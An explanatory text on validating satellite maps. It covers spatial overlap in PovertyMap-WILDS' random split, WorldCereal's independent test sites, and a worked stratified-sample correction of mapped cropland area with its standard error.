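PovertyMap-WILDS runs its main test on countries left out of training, but its comparison score comes from places within the training countries. Koh and colleagues split those places at random, so some training and test images overlap on the ground. The comparison correlation of 0.82 may therefore be too high, which would also exaggerate the drop to 0.78 in new countries. They defend the random split by arguing that, as surveys cover more of a country, memorizing nearby places becomes a legitimate way to predict. That is reasonable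 for filling small gaps in a survey, but it complicates the mixed-to-test control, because its training images from the test countries may lie close to the test places. Some of the recovery in rural areas, from 0.46 to 0.60, could come from memorizing nearby places rather than from learning how wealth looks in those countries.

Testing a map on a separate random sample of sites avoids the problem. The WorldCereal team, which maps crops worldwide, split its training data at random, without regard to distance, but tested its cropland map on 50,000 other sites. It drew these sites before making the map, and several experts labelled them. Because individual crops are hard to identify from above, the team compared its maps of them with photographs taken from roads instead.

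### Correcting a mapped area

Governments often want a total, such as the area of cropland. Counting the map's pixels gives a biased total unless the area of missed cropland equals the area wrongly labelled as cropland. The mapped area divided by the true area equals recall divided by precision. For WorldCover in Africa, recall is 0.508 and precision is 0.714, which gives a ratio of 0.71, so the map shows about 29% too little cropland.

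A reference sample can correct a map's cropland total. In an invented country of 100,000 km², the map shows 20,000 km² of cropland. Experts label 200 random points inside the mapped cropland and 400 outside it.

| Map class | Mapped area | Points | Points that are cropland | Estimated cropland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropland | 20,000 km² | 200 | 140 (70%) | 14,000 km² |
| Other land | 80,000 km² | 400 | 60 (15%) | 12,000 km² |
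| Total | 100,000 km² | 600 | 200 | 26,000 km² |

The corrected cropland area is 26,000 km², 30% more than the map shows. The map is 82% accurate, but it misses a large area of cropland because its small error rate outside the mapped cropland applies to four-fifths of the country. The estimate has to weight each mapped class by its area, because the experts deliberately placed a third of the points in the fifth of the country mapped as cropland. Using the unweighted share of points that are cropland, 200 out of 600, would give 33,000 km².

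With W for each class's share of the country, p for the share of its points that are cropland and n for its number of points, the standard error is

$$100{,}000 \times \sqrt{\sum_h \frac{W_h^2 \, p_h (1 - p_h)}{n_h - 1}} \approx 1{,}600 \text{ km}^2.$$

The 95% interval is about 22,900 to 29,100 km², so 600 points are enough to show that the map's total is too low.

A map can get the total amount of cropland about right while putting much of it in the wrong places. In Uganda, Esri's map had a precision of 0.40 and a recall of 0.42, meaning that 60% of the cropland it showed was something else and it missed 58% of the real cropland. These errors nearly cancel, which implies a total only about 5% too high.

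A correction calculated for one country also cannot be assumed to work in its neighbour. By the same calculation, Dynamic World showed about twice the true area of cropland in Kenya and about a fifth of the true area in Tanzania, so applying Kenya's correction in Tanzania would halve an estimate that is already too low.
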